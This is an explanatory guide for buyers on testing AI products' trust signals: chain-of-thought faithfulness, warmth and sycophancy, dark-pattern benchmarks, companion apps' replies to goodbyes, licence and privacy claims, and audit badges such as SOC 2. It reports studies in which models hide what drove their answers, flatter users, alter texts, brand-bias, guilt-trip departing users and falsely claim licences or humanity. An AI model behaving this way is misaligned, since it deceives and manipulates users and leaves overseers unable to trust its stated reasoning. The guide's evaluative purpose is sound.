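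None of these checks shows that the system used the source. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, even the relevant links came from a search that ran after ChatGPT had written the answer. When a tool works from the buyer's own documents, the buyer can test this by changing a fact in the source. For example, the buyer can change a patient's dose in a test record from 50 milligrams to 75 and ask for the summary again. If the summary still lists 50, the cited passage didn't determine that figure.

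### Does the stated reasoning match what drove the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful, because a model may write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three criteria. The reasoning should be sufficient to determine the answer. It should be complete, including everything in the question that affected the answer. It should also be necessary, so that changing it changes the answer.

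Researchers often test completeness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers look for any mention of it in the reasoning. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 questions and mentions the hint on 20 of them, its faithfulness rate on this test is 40 per cent.

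Yanda Chen and colleagues used this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The type of training predicted the rate better than the model's size did. Models mentioned hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases, and hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5 per cent.

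These rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A model may also behave differently on real work, where nobody has planted a hint.

Young's keyword analysis found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the hidden thinking text and about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the raw reasoning. A buyer whose product displays only a summary should therefore test the summary, because a good result for the full text may not apply to it.

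Researchers test whether a reasoning step is necessary by removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports results for 16 models. In general-purpose models, removing a step changed the answer less than 18 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, removing a step changed the answer 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks, but 24 per cent on medical questions. Some tasks were as simple as telling whether a review is positive, which a capable model can probably do without any steps. An unnecessary step may still be true, but it isn't good evidence of how the model reached its answer.

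*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites evidence that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Displayed reasoning may therefore be most informative on hard problems with many steps, and least informative when the model can easily find the answer.

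A buyer usually can't remove steps from a commercial model's reasoning, but it can test the reasons the product gives. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a lending tool refuses an applicant and gives the reason that her income is below £30,000. The buyer resubmits the application with an income of £35,000 and everything else the same. If the tool still refuses, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. The buyer should also change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the postcode. If that reverses the decision, the explanation left out something important. The buyer should run each version several times.

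### Explanations from a remote service

A customer who receives only a decision and one explanation can't do any of this. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who gives a false reason for turning someone away, and prove that a single explanation can't stop the service from lying about why it made a decision. The service can hide a discriminatory reason behind one that fits the customer's case. A company can also give explanations that make its model look fairer than it is.

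Comparing several explanations can reveal a contradiction. Suppose a lender tells one applicant that it refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000, but gives a loan to another applicant who earns £28,000. The lender's statement must be false, although neither applicant could have discovered this alone. Consumer groups, journalists and regulators can collect explanations from many customers and compare every pair, which means 1,225 comparisons for fifty explanations.

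This works only if the explanations are specific. If the lender says that "income was among the factors we considered", no other case can contradict it, so a buyer should ask for the rule or threshold that decided the case. Even if no contradictions turn up, the explanations may be untrue, because a false reason can fit every case collected. The lender may also have changed its model between decisions, so the cases should be close together in time. A regulator with access to the model can avoid most of these problems by running the cases itself.

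### When people can catch errors with these displays

Citations and explanations can still be useful even if they don't reflect how the system produced the answer. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it, and a lawyer can read a cited judgment even if the chatbot found it after writing its answer. The European Union service's expert reviewers could flag bad sources only because the service cited them.

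Some experiments also show ordinary users benefiting. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations linked each claim to the steps of the data analysis behind it. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with the citations than with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with either computer code or no explanation. The researchers suggest the steps were easier to follow than the code.

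Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 cases at first, and in 165 after seeing explanations of both. Only 21 people took part, and the researchers made sure that every explanation was truthful. Some explanations of the weaker answers stated that the response had "no traceable origin" or that it focused on a single aspect of the topic. To get the same benefit, a vendor would have to print such warnings under its own product's answers.

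A good display helps only people who use it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which checking the sources made people better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong answers. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites evidence that highlighting parts of a model's reasoning helps people recognise correct answers but can make wrong ones persuasive.

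Making a model's reasoning easier to read doesn't show that it is accurate either. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 people understood a model's reasoning better as an interactive diagram than as raw text, but it doesn't claim that the reasoning matches what happens inside the model.

A buyer can give more weight to citations, explanations and displays of reasoning when its users have the knowledge, time and access to check them. A law firm could require a lawyer to open every cited case before filing a document and record any that don't support the text. The firm could use those records to keep a running estimate of the tool's citation error rate.

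## Testing signs of care, privacy and expertise

Citations and displays of reasoning affect whether people believe an answer, while sympathy, claims to be a doctor and promises of privacy affect whether people believe a chatbot is on their side. A buyer can test a friendly manner by creating situations in which pleasing the user conflicts with serving them, such as when the user is wrong or wants to leave. Claims of expertise and privacy need checks outside the conversation.

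### Does warmth cost accuracy?

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026, first released in July 2025). They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

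The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests, with error rates rising by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, less than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer as a belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack, which most models label a hoax but a warm one might label "an interesting response".

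The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth probably caused the extra mistakes. The warm models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. A vendor's benchmark results might therefore not reveal the problem. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be.

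The five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more sophisticated training methods. The study shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a particular friendly product has lost.

A buyer can test whether a chatbot makes more mistakes when users share their feelings or suggest a wrong answer. A pharmacy chain, for example, could collect 100 questions with known answers and ask each one in three separate conversations: alone, with a remark such as "I've had an awful week", and with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. If the chatbot gets 6 questions wrong when asked plainly and 21 wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, the suggestion probably caused most of the 15 extra mistakes. Asking the plain version twice shows how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same.

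### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested chatbots with 660 prompts in six categories:

- Brand bias, such as favouring the developer's own model when a user asks which chatbot is best.
- User retention, such as posing as a friend to a lonely user.
- Sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false beliefs.
- Anthropomorphism, such as claiming human feelings or experiences.
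- Harmful generation, such as writing an essay in favour of starvation diets.
- Sneaking, which means changing the meaning of a text that the user only wanted rephrased or summarised.

The researchers wrote sample prompts, had language models write more, and reviewed the results. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three language models judged every reply. They reported that 48 per cent of replies overall showed the pattern being tested, with rates of 79 per cent for sneaking and 13 per cent for sycophancy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30 per cent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61 per cent.

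These headline figures match the ratings of GPT-4o, the strictest of the three judges. As judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro found the patterns in 43 per cent of replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found them in 32 per cent. All three judges gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies the lowest rate and GPT-3.5 Turbo's the highest or joint highest, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

Three people also labelled 1,680 replies. Their agreement with the model judges was measured using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was at least 0.90 for harmful content, but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking, the most common pattern, and as low as 0.27 for sycophancy. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the other judges towards Google's own models on brand bias.

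The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 newer models on 969 opening messages. Real ChatGPT users wrote 322 of them, and language models produced the rest by rewriting similar messages. The researchers judged the replies against nine rules based partly on advice from psychologists. For example, a chatbot shouldn't flatter people unprompted, claim to have a body or hobbies, or hide that it is an AI from someone who treats it as a person. The researchers paired each message with the rules that a reply to it might break, which made 3,147 checks in all.

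| Company | Rate on DarkBench (older models) | Rate on EUDAIMONIA (newest model tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30–36% | 28.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 48–61% | 19.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | 48–56% | about 34% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Mistral | 56–59% | not tested |
| Meta | 61% (Llama 3 70B) | not tested |
| xAI | not tested | 13.8% (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | not tested | about 60% |

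The two benchmarks test different things, so companies can be compared only within a column. Kran and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's low rates reflected its emphasis on safety, but OpenAI and xAI both do better than Anthropic on the newer benchmark. In 19 months, Grok went from the highest rate of any model, 67.3 per cent, to the lowest. A company's reputation, good or bad, is weak evidence about its current model.

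Even Grok 4.7 broke at least one rule on 32.2 per cent of the messages, and it failed 53.1 per cent of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI. Claude Opus 5.5 did 16.3 points worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on disclosure, although it broke rules slightly less often overall. A buyer who cares about one kind of behaviour should look at the figure for that behaviour.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, but the ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it. The opening messages had been public since May 2026, so developers could have trained on them. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations that they kept secret, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates. Some other models did much worse in longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to 14th, mainly because it flattered users more and imitated human speech more.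 A buyer who tests only first replies could miss such a decline.

A chatbot that breaks one of this benchmark's rules has behaved in a way that earlier research links to risk, but that doesn't show that anyone came to harm. People may also reasonably disagree with some of the rules, such as the one against a chatbot using "we" as if it were human.

### What users notice

Users often miss flattery. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot reply in random order, and asked whether either reply felt manipulative. Thirty-one noticed a chatbot slipping product recommendations into advice about sleep, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery about the user's intelligence. One woman, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said that if a chatbot told her she was in the top 1 or 2 per cent, she would "immediately assume that the AI is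 right".

In another scenario, a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming", but had second thoughts after reading the more careful reply. Real users see only one reply, so they probably notice less than the participants did. The participants were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, so the results may not apply to other groups.

Some people recognised the flattery and still liked it. One preferred the flattering answer about her IQ because it gave her a definite number, although she didn't entirely believe it.

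### Do warnings help?

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third also warned that such agreement could harm their relationships and well-being.

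The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their opinion of its objectivity and their interest in using it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. None of the labels reliably changed how right people thought they had been in the conflict, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, a drop of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right.

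A vendor that measured only trust would conclude that its warning worked. The warning might also make the vendor look honest while the chatbot went on influencing people as before.

A warning may work better if it appears while the manipulation is happening. *AI Watchdog* describes a separate program that monitors a conversation and alerts the user to manipulative replies. In an experiment with 150 people, those who got no alerts followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for those alerted as the manipulation happened. Briefing people beforehand didn't significantly reduce the rate, and neither did making them write a response to each alert. Most people never reported a manipulative reply, so the alerts seem to have changed their decisions without making them better at recognising manipulation.

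Each group had only about 30 people, and the tasks were planning a trip and researching a presentation. Advice on a quarrel may be harder to resist, because it concerns how users see their own conduct.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

A companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, often earns more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six such apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. No real users were leaving, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two people classified 200 replies from each app.

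| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss. In some, the chatbot acted as if it could physically stop the user from going.

The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. Of 250 sampled people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.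 In a later experiment, such tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so companies that use them may lose customers in the long run.

Anyone can repeat the first test by starting 20 new conversations, saying goodbye after a few messages in each and saving the replies. An app with PolyBuzz's rate of manipulative replies would almost certainly send at least one. An app with Chai's rate would have about a 1 in 18 chance of sending none.

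### Warmth without deception

A friendly manner can help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Kran and colleagues cite evidence that human-like chatbots can comfort people and help them talk about their problems. A lonely person who knows that the companion is software may reasonably want it to be kind. A frightened patient may stop reading a blunt answer.

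AI can also be warm without the behaviour these studies criticise. Flourish, an emotionally supportive companion, never tried to keep a departing user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though nobody yet knows whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. Huang and colleagues' rules are only defaults, and an informed adult can ask for role-play.

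A buyer therefore shouldn't rate a product lower for its tone. The tests above check whether a friendly product still corrects mistakes, admits to being software and lets people leave.

### Checking a licence or a human reviewer

In Shi and colleagues' study, 29 of the 34 people noticed the manipulation when a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor and gave a licence number. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that therapist chatbots made by Instagram users also claimed to be licensed, and that one gave a licence number when asked.

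No chatbot holds a professional licence, so any chatbot that claims to is giving false information. The vendor may still employ licensed people, and a buyer can check this in three steps.

1. Ask the vendor in writing for the professional's full name, occupation and licence number, and for the authority that issued the licence. The chatbot's own answer isn't evidence, because it may invent one.
2. Look up the person in the authority's public register. Find the register independently, because a link from the chatbot could lead to a fake one. Check that the name and number match, that the licence is current, and that it covers the service offered and the place where the user lives.
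3. Contact the professional through the register or their workplace, and ask whether they work with the vendor. A vendor could have copied a real person's number without their knowledge.

If everything matches, a qualified person is involved, but they may never see a user's conversation. Many services say that a named doctor "reviews" their answers, which could mean anything from reading every reply to approving a few templates. If a service sends 6,000 answers a day, reading them all at two minutes each would take 200 hours, so one doctor can't be doing it. No human has read an answer that arrives within three seconds, either.

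The buyer should ask what share of answers the doctor reads and whether the doctor reads them before the user does. The buyer should also ask for recent examples of answers the doctor changed, and can send a few test questions that any doctor would want to follow up, such as one that mentions chest pain, to see whether a person responds.

### Checking a promise about data

People may share personal details even with services they don't fully trust. *The dark side of AI anthropomorphism*, by Hasan, Ojala and colleagues, argues that human-like features encourage this, based on interviews with 14 consumers and experts in 2021. One consumer accepted losing privacy in order to use such services. So few interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest a reason to check a privacy promise before staff or customers start using a product.

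The vendor of WardBrief, a fictional note summariser, promises "We never train on your data". A hospital can check this promise in four stages, starting with the cheapest.

1. Read the contract and the retention terms. The hospital should find out whether "your data" includes summaries, staff feedback and notes with the names removed, and whether "train" excludes uses such as "improving our services". It also needs to know how long the vendor and its suppliers keep the notes, whether deletion covers backups, and whether the vendor can change the terms without consent. The contract shows what the vendor may do and what the hospital can claim if it breaks the promise, but not what the vendor actually does.
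2. Compare the contract with the wording in the product. A vendor might promise not to train on conversations but make an exception for any that a user rates with a thumbs-up. The free version may also have different terms from the paid one. This comparison can reveal that the product misleads its users even when the vendor keeps to the contract. If the two texts agree, they could still both be untrue.
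3. Watch the network traffic. A technician can route a test device's connection through a program that records what the app sends and to which companies. This can reveal undisclosed advertising or tracking services. It can't show what the vendor does with notes after they reach its own servers, and some apps block this kind of inspection.
4. Plant marked data and look for it later. The hospital creates fictional patients and gives each one a unique email address that it uses nowhere else. A message to one of these addresses would suggest that somebody shared or leaked the data. The hospital can also add an invented fact to a test record, delete the record, and later ask the vendor for a copy of everything it still holds.

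Planted data can also provide evidence of training. Suppose the hospital gives each of 100 fictional patients a random six-digit code, then months later asks a new version of the model for the codes from an account with no access to the records. If the model guessed once for each patient, the chance of getting any code right would be about 1 in 10,000. Even one correct code would therefore be strong evidence that the notes had reached the model, though perhaps through a search tool or a leak rather than training. If no codes appear, the hospital has learned little, because a model may not memorise a detail it saw only once.

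Simon Koch and colleagues combined the third and fourth checks in a 2022 study of iPhone apps. Apple requires developers to fill in a privacy label that lists the data their app collects. The researchers opened 1,687 apps without touching anything in them and compared the traffic with the labels, using planted data to recognise personal information. At least 276 apps, or about 16 per cent, sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true number may be higher, because many apps collect more once someone signs in and uses them. The apps weren't specifically AI products, but the study shows that labels filled in by developers can be wrong even on an official app store.

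None of these checks can prove that a vendor never trains on the hospital's notes, so the hospital should also consider what the vendor would gain by breaking its promise. A free app that sells advertising can make money from personal data. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts at the time of De Freitas and colleagues' study. WardBrief's vendor would gain better training material, but it could lose its hospital customers if they found out. That risk deters the vendor only if the hospitals have some chance of finding out.

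The hospital can increase both the chance that a breach is discovered and the cost to the vendor. It can ask for fixed compensation for each breach, the right to have an independent auditor inspect the vendor's training records, and notice if another company buys the vendor. These terms would be expensive for a vendor that intended to break the promise, so accepting them is a better sign than the sentence on its website. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can remove names and dates of birth before it sends any notes, though an unusual medical history may still identify a patient.

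## Judging certificates, seals and labels

Few hospitals have the resources to inspect every vendor's records, so most rely on someone else's audit. Often they see only a badge on the vendor's website, and the audit behind it may cover much less than they assume.

### What four common badges cover

| Badge | Who stands behind it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A licensed accounting firm | The vendor's safeguards for customers' data | Whether the model's answers are right |
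| ISO 27001 | A certification body | How management handles information security | Whether the defences would stop a particular attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How management governs the AI it develops or uses | How well any one model performs |
| CE marking | The manufacturer, sometimes with an outside body | Whether a product meets the EU laws that apply to it | Uses the manufacturer didn't declare |

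SOC 2 is a report rather than a certificate. The vendor describes its system and its controls, which are routine safeguards such as closing a former employee's account within a day, and an accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". A report that includes processing integrity may not cover the accuracy of an AI's output, although the name suggests it does. An auditor could confirm that every patient's notes reach WardBrief, the invented summariser, and that every summary reaches the right doctor, without judging whether the summaries are correct.

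To certify a company under ISO 27001, an international standard, a certification body examines how the company identifies security risks, assigns responsibility for them and reviews its own work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The security blog SimeonOnSecurity points out that companies with ISO 27001 certificates still suffer breaches, and that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't certify that a deployed model gives consistent answers under attack. A vendor whose summariser makes errors in one patient summary in ten could probably still earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it had assessed that risk, put someone in charge of it and kept the records.

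A manufacturer that puts a CE marking on a product declares that the product meets the relevant EU laws, and often no outsider has checked. Medical software above the lowest risk class is an exception. An independent "notified body" has to assess it and the manufacturer needs clinical evidence, so the marking is some evidence of the quality of the software's answers. It still covers only the declared use, so software marked for adults' chest X-rays may be unsafe for children's. The EU's AI Act will also require the marking on high-risk systems, but for most of the uses it lists, including hiring, the vendor will assess its own system.

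People easily assume a badge covers more than it does. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal for shopping websites. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it led shoppers to expect better products. A hospital would make the same mistake if it chose WardBrief because it took the SOC 2 badge as a sign of accurate summaries.

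### Why expense alone proves little

Liao and Sundar advise favouring signals that an undeserving vendor would struggle to produce. Tausch and colleagues explain that this advice comes from evolutionary psychology, where the argument is that humans came to favour signals that are reliable and take a lot of resources to produce. Tausch and colleagues infer that mathematical proofs of an AI system's behaviour should be the hardest signals to abuse, because they take a lot of time and computing power.

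In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree could identify able workers even if the course taught them nothing useful, as long as less able people found the degree harder to earn.

A badge separates good vendors from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less than they gain from it and the bad ones more. Suppose a security certificate brings any vendor £200,000 in extra profit. A sound vendor already protects its data and needs to spend only £40,000 on the audit. An unsound one would have to spend £300,000 hiring staff and rebuilding its systems. Only the sound vendor will apply, so a buyer can treat the certificate as evidence that a vendor is sound.

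Suppose the badge is worth £200,000 to each vendor and costs both the same. At £150,000 both buy it, and at £250,000 neither does. No single price separates them, so an expensive badge can be as uninformative as a cheap one. If the certifier accepts invented evidence, the unsound vendor no longer has to rebuild anything and pays only for the audit.

A flat certification fee can deter unsound vendors if they gain less from the certificate than sound vendors do. If customers discovered an unsound vendor's faults and left within months, the vendor might gain only £60,000 and would lose money by paying a £100,000 fee. This is more plausible for a tool that makes obvious mistakes than for one with weak security, which customers may not notice for years.

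The risk of exposure also adds to an unsound vendor's cost. If a false certificate costs £10,000 and carries a 5 per cent chance of losing £2 million in business, its expected cost is 10,000 + 0.05 × 2,000,000 = £110,000. At a 20 per cent chance, the expected cost is £410,000. A vendor that expects to gain between £110,000 and £410,000 from the certificate would therefore profit from cheating at the lower risk but not at the higher one.

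Tausch and colleagues may be right that proofs are hard to abuse, but that is because no valid proof can exist for a property the system lacks, not because proofs are expensive. This protects only buyers who have someone check the proof, since any vendor can write "mathematically verified" on its website for free.

### What a badge does to the odds

Suppose 70 of every 100 vendors protect customers' data as well as they say. A buyer who picks at random has a 70 per cent chance of getting one that does. How much a badge changes that chance depends on which vendors get badges.

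| Situation | Sound vendors with a badge (of 70) | Unsound vendors with a badge (of 30) | Chance that a vendor with a badge is sound | Chance that a vendor without one is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apply; a strict certifier passes 90% of sound and 10% of unsound vendors | 63 | 3 | 95% | 21% |
| All apply; a lax certifier passes 90% of sound and 80% of unsound vendors | 63 | 24 | 72% | 54% |
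| The certifier is lax, and only 30% of sound vendors bother to get the badge | 21 | 24 | 47% | 89% |

The lax certifier's badge raises the chance from 70 per cent to 72, which hardly helps the buyer. In the last row, a buyer who insists on the badge does worse than one who picks at random, so vendors without it are the better choice.

The calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that a vendor is sound start at 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. A badge multiplies them by the share of sound vendors that hold it, divided by the share of unsound vendors that do. For the strict certifier, this ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, which gives odds of 21 to 1, or 95 per cent. In the last row, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. A badge is evidence in a vendor's favour only when the ratio is above 1.

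Buyers rarely know what share of sound vendors have a given badge, or what share of unsound ones do. They can ask the certifier how many applicants it has turned away or how often it finds faults. A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean the certifier is lax, because companies often have a trial audit first and fix the problems it finds. Buyers can also ask why a sound vendor might not have the badge. A five-person company with good security may not have paid for an audit yet.

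### The privacy seals of the early web

On the early web, TRUSTe sold websites a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't, using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor tested websites by downloading their programs and giving them new email addresses to see how much spam arrived. About 5 per cent of the TRUSTe sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the others. Sites with BBBOnLine, a rival seal with stricter rules, did slightly better than average.

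Most sites with the TRUSTe seal were fine, but a site with the seal was more likely to be bad than one without it. Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site with something to hide may gain a lot. In the terms of the example above, the unsound vendors benefited more, and the certifier's rules weren't strict enough to keep them out. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered spam and harmful downloads, which the seal didn't cover, although visitors probably didn't make that distinction.

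TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every site with its seal each year, but in 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also said TRUSTe had let customers keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled and agreed to pay $200,000. Most of these lapses came after Edelman collected his data, so they can't explain his result. Skipped checks are a separate way for a seal to fail, because a site that deserved the seal in 2007 might not have deserved it in 2012.

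### The Delve allegations

A serious recent dispute over software badges concerns Delve, a company founded in 2023 that helps businesses prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and advertised that its AI could make a company compliant in days. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, who claimed to work for one of its customers, accused Delve of fraud.

In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that the company of that name gave customers ready-made evidence of events that never happened, such as minutes of board meetings. Customers could accept ten standard risks as their own risk assessment and three invented security incidents as their emergency exercise. Delve also gave each customer a "trust page", a public web page listing security measures. According to DeepDelver, the page was complete before the customer had done any work, and it listed a penetration test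 (a simulated attack by hired testers) and data recovery exercises that DeepDelver's company never carried out.

DeepDelver's central allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without real checks. Under SOC 2 rules, a firm that sets up a company's controls can't also judge them.

Much of the evidence came from a spreadsheet of links to audit reports that leaked in late 2025. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used identical templates, and that their conclusions and test results were complete before the customers had supplied a company description, a network diagram or any evidence. Identical wording alone would prove little, because auditors reuse standard text and many small software companies run on the same cloud services. Test results written before anyone had seen the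 evidence would be much more serious. But Captain Compliance calls the leaked documents drafts, and they don't show what matters most, which is what the audit firms did between receiving a draft and signing it.

DeepDelver has a reason to blame Delve. The writer admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken too long, and that the false trust page helped it win business. The admissions also lend the account some credibility, because people seldom invent details that embarrass them.

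Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. DeepDelver names Lovable, an AI company, among the customers with identical reports. Lovable has said that it isn't a Delve customer, which doesn't rule out that it used to be one.

Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Delve's chief operating officer, Selin Kocalar, confirmed the split, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. The split doesn't establish whether the audits were sound, and by then Delve also faced a separate accusation that it had sold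 a customer's open-source software as its own.

Analytics Drift reported that, as of 4 April 2026, there had been no SEC investigation, no enforcement under the US health privacy law HIPAA, and no ruling from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which sets the rules for SOC 2. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (May 2026) still referred to allegations. Neither reports a court judgment. A buyer who holds a report prepared through Delve should treat it as unverified rather than false, and check for later rulings.

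If the allegations against Delve are true, a customer's security had no effect on whether it passed. DeepDelver says Delve told customers that none of them had ever failed an audit, and that it signed off DeepDelver's own company under HIPAA although some laptops had no disk encryption. When sound and unsound companies pass at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and a badge leaves the chance at 70 per cent. Many of Delve's customers may have had excellent security, but their reports would not have shown it.

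The low price was also a warning. DeepDelver's company negotiated it down from $15,000 to $6,000, which covered a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all of it had gone to the penetration test, the testers would have been paid $30 an hour, which is very little for skilled security work.

In August 2026, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* warned that the whole market was repeating the mistakes of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after auditing the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting. The warning is a company press release, so it isn't independent evidence of how common bad SOC 2 reports are. But the comparison does fit the basic problem, which is that an auditor whose clients want a quick pass has a reason to give them one.

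### Do labels on AI systems change what people think?

Experiments on whether labels raise trust in AI have had conflicting results. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects, from three experiments with invented AI systems. In the first two, 128 and 232 people, recruited mainly through social media, imagined applying for a job at a company that used AI to assess applications. A "trustworthy AI" label raised their trust in the system and their willingness to use it. A label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one and raised trust in the system's competence by 2.63 points on a seven-point scale.

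The effect was smaller in the third experiment, which had 846 participants chosen to resemble the UK population. Trust in the system's competence averaged 5.06 with the detailed label and 4.27 without it, and the effect was about the same whether the AI screened job applications or recommended music. This time the researchers told people outright when a system had no label, which should have widened the gap if anything. The very large effects in the second experiment were therefore probably due partly to who took part.

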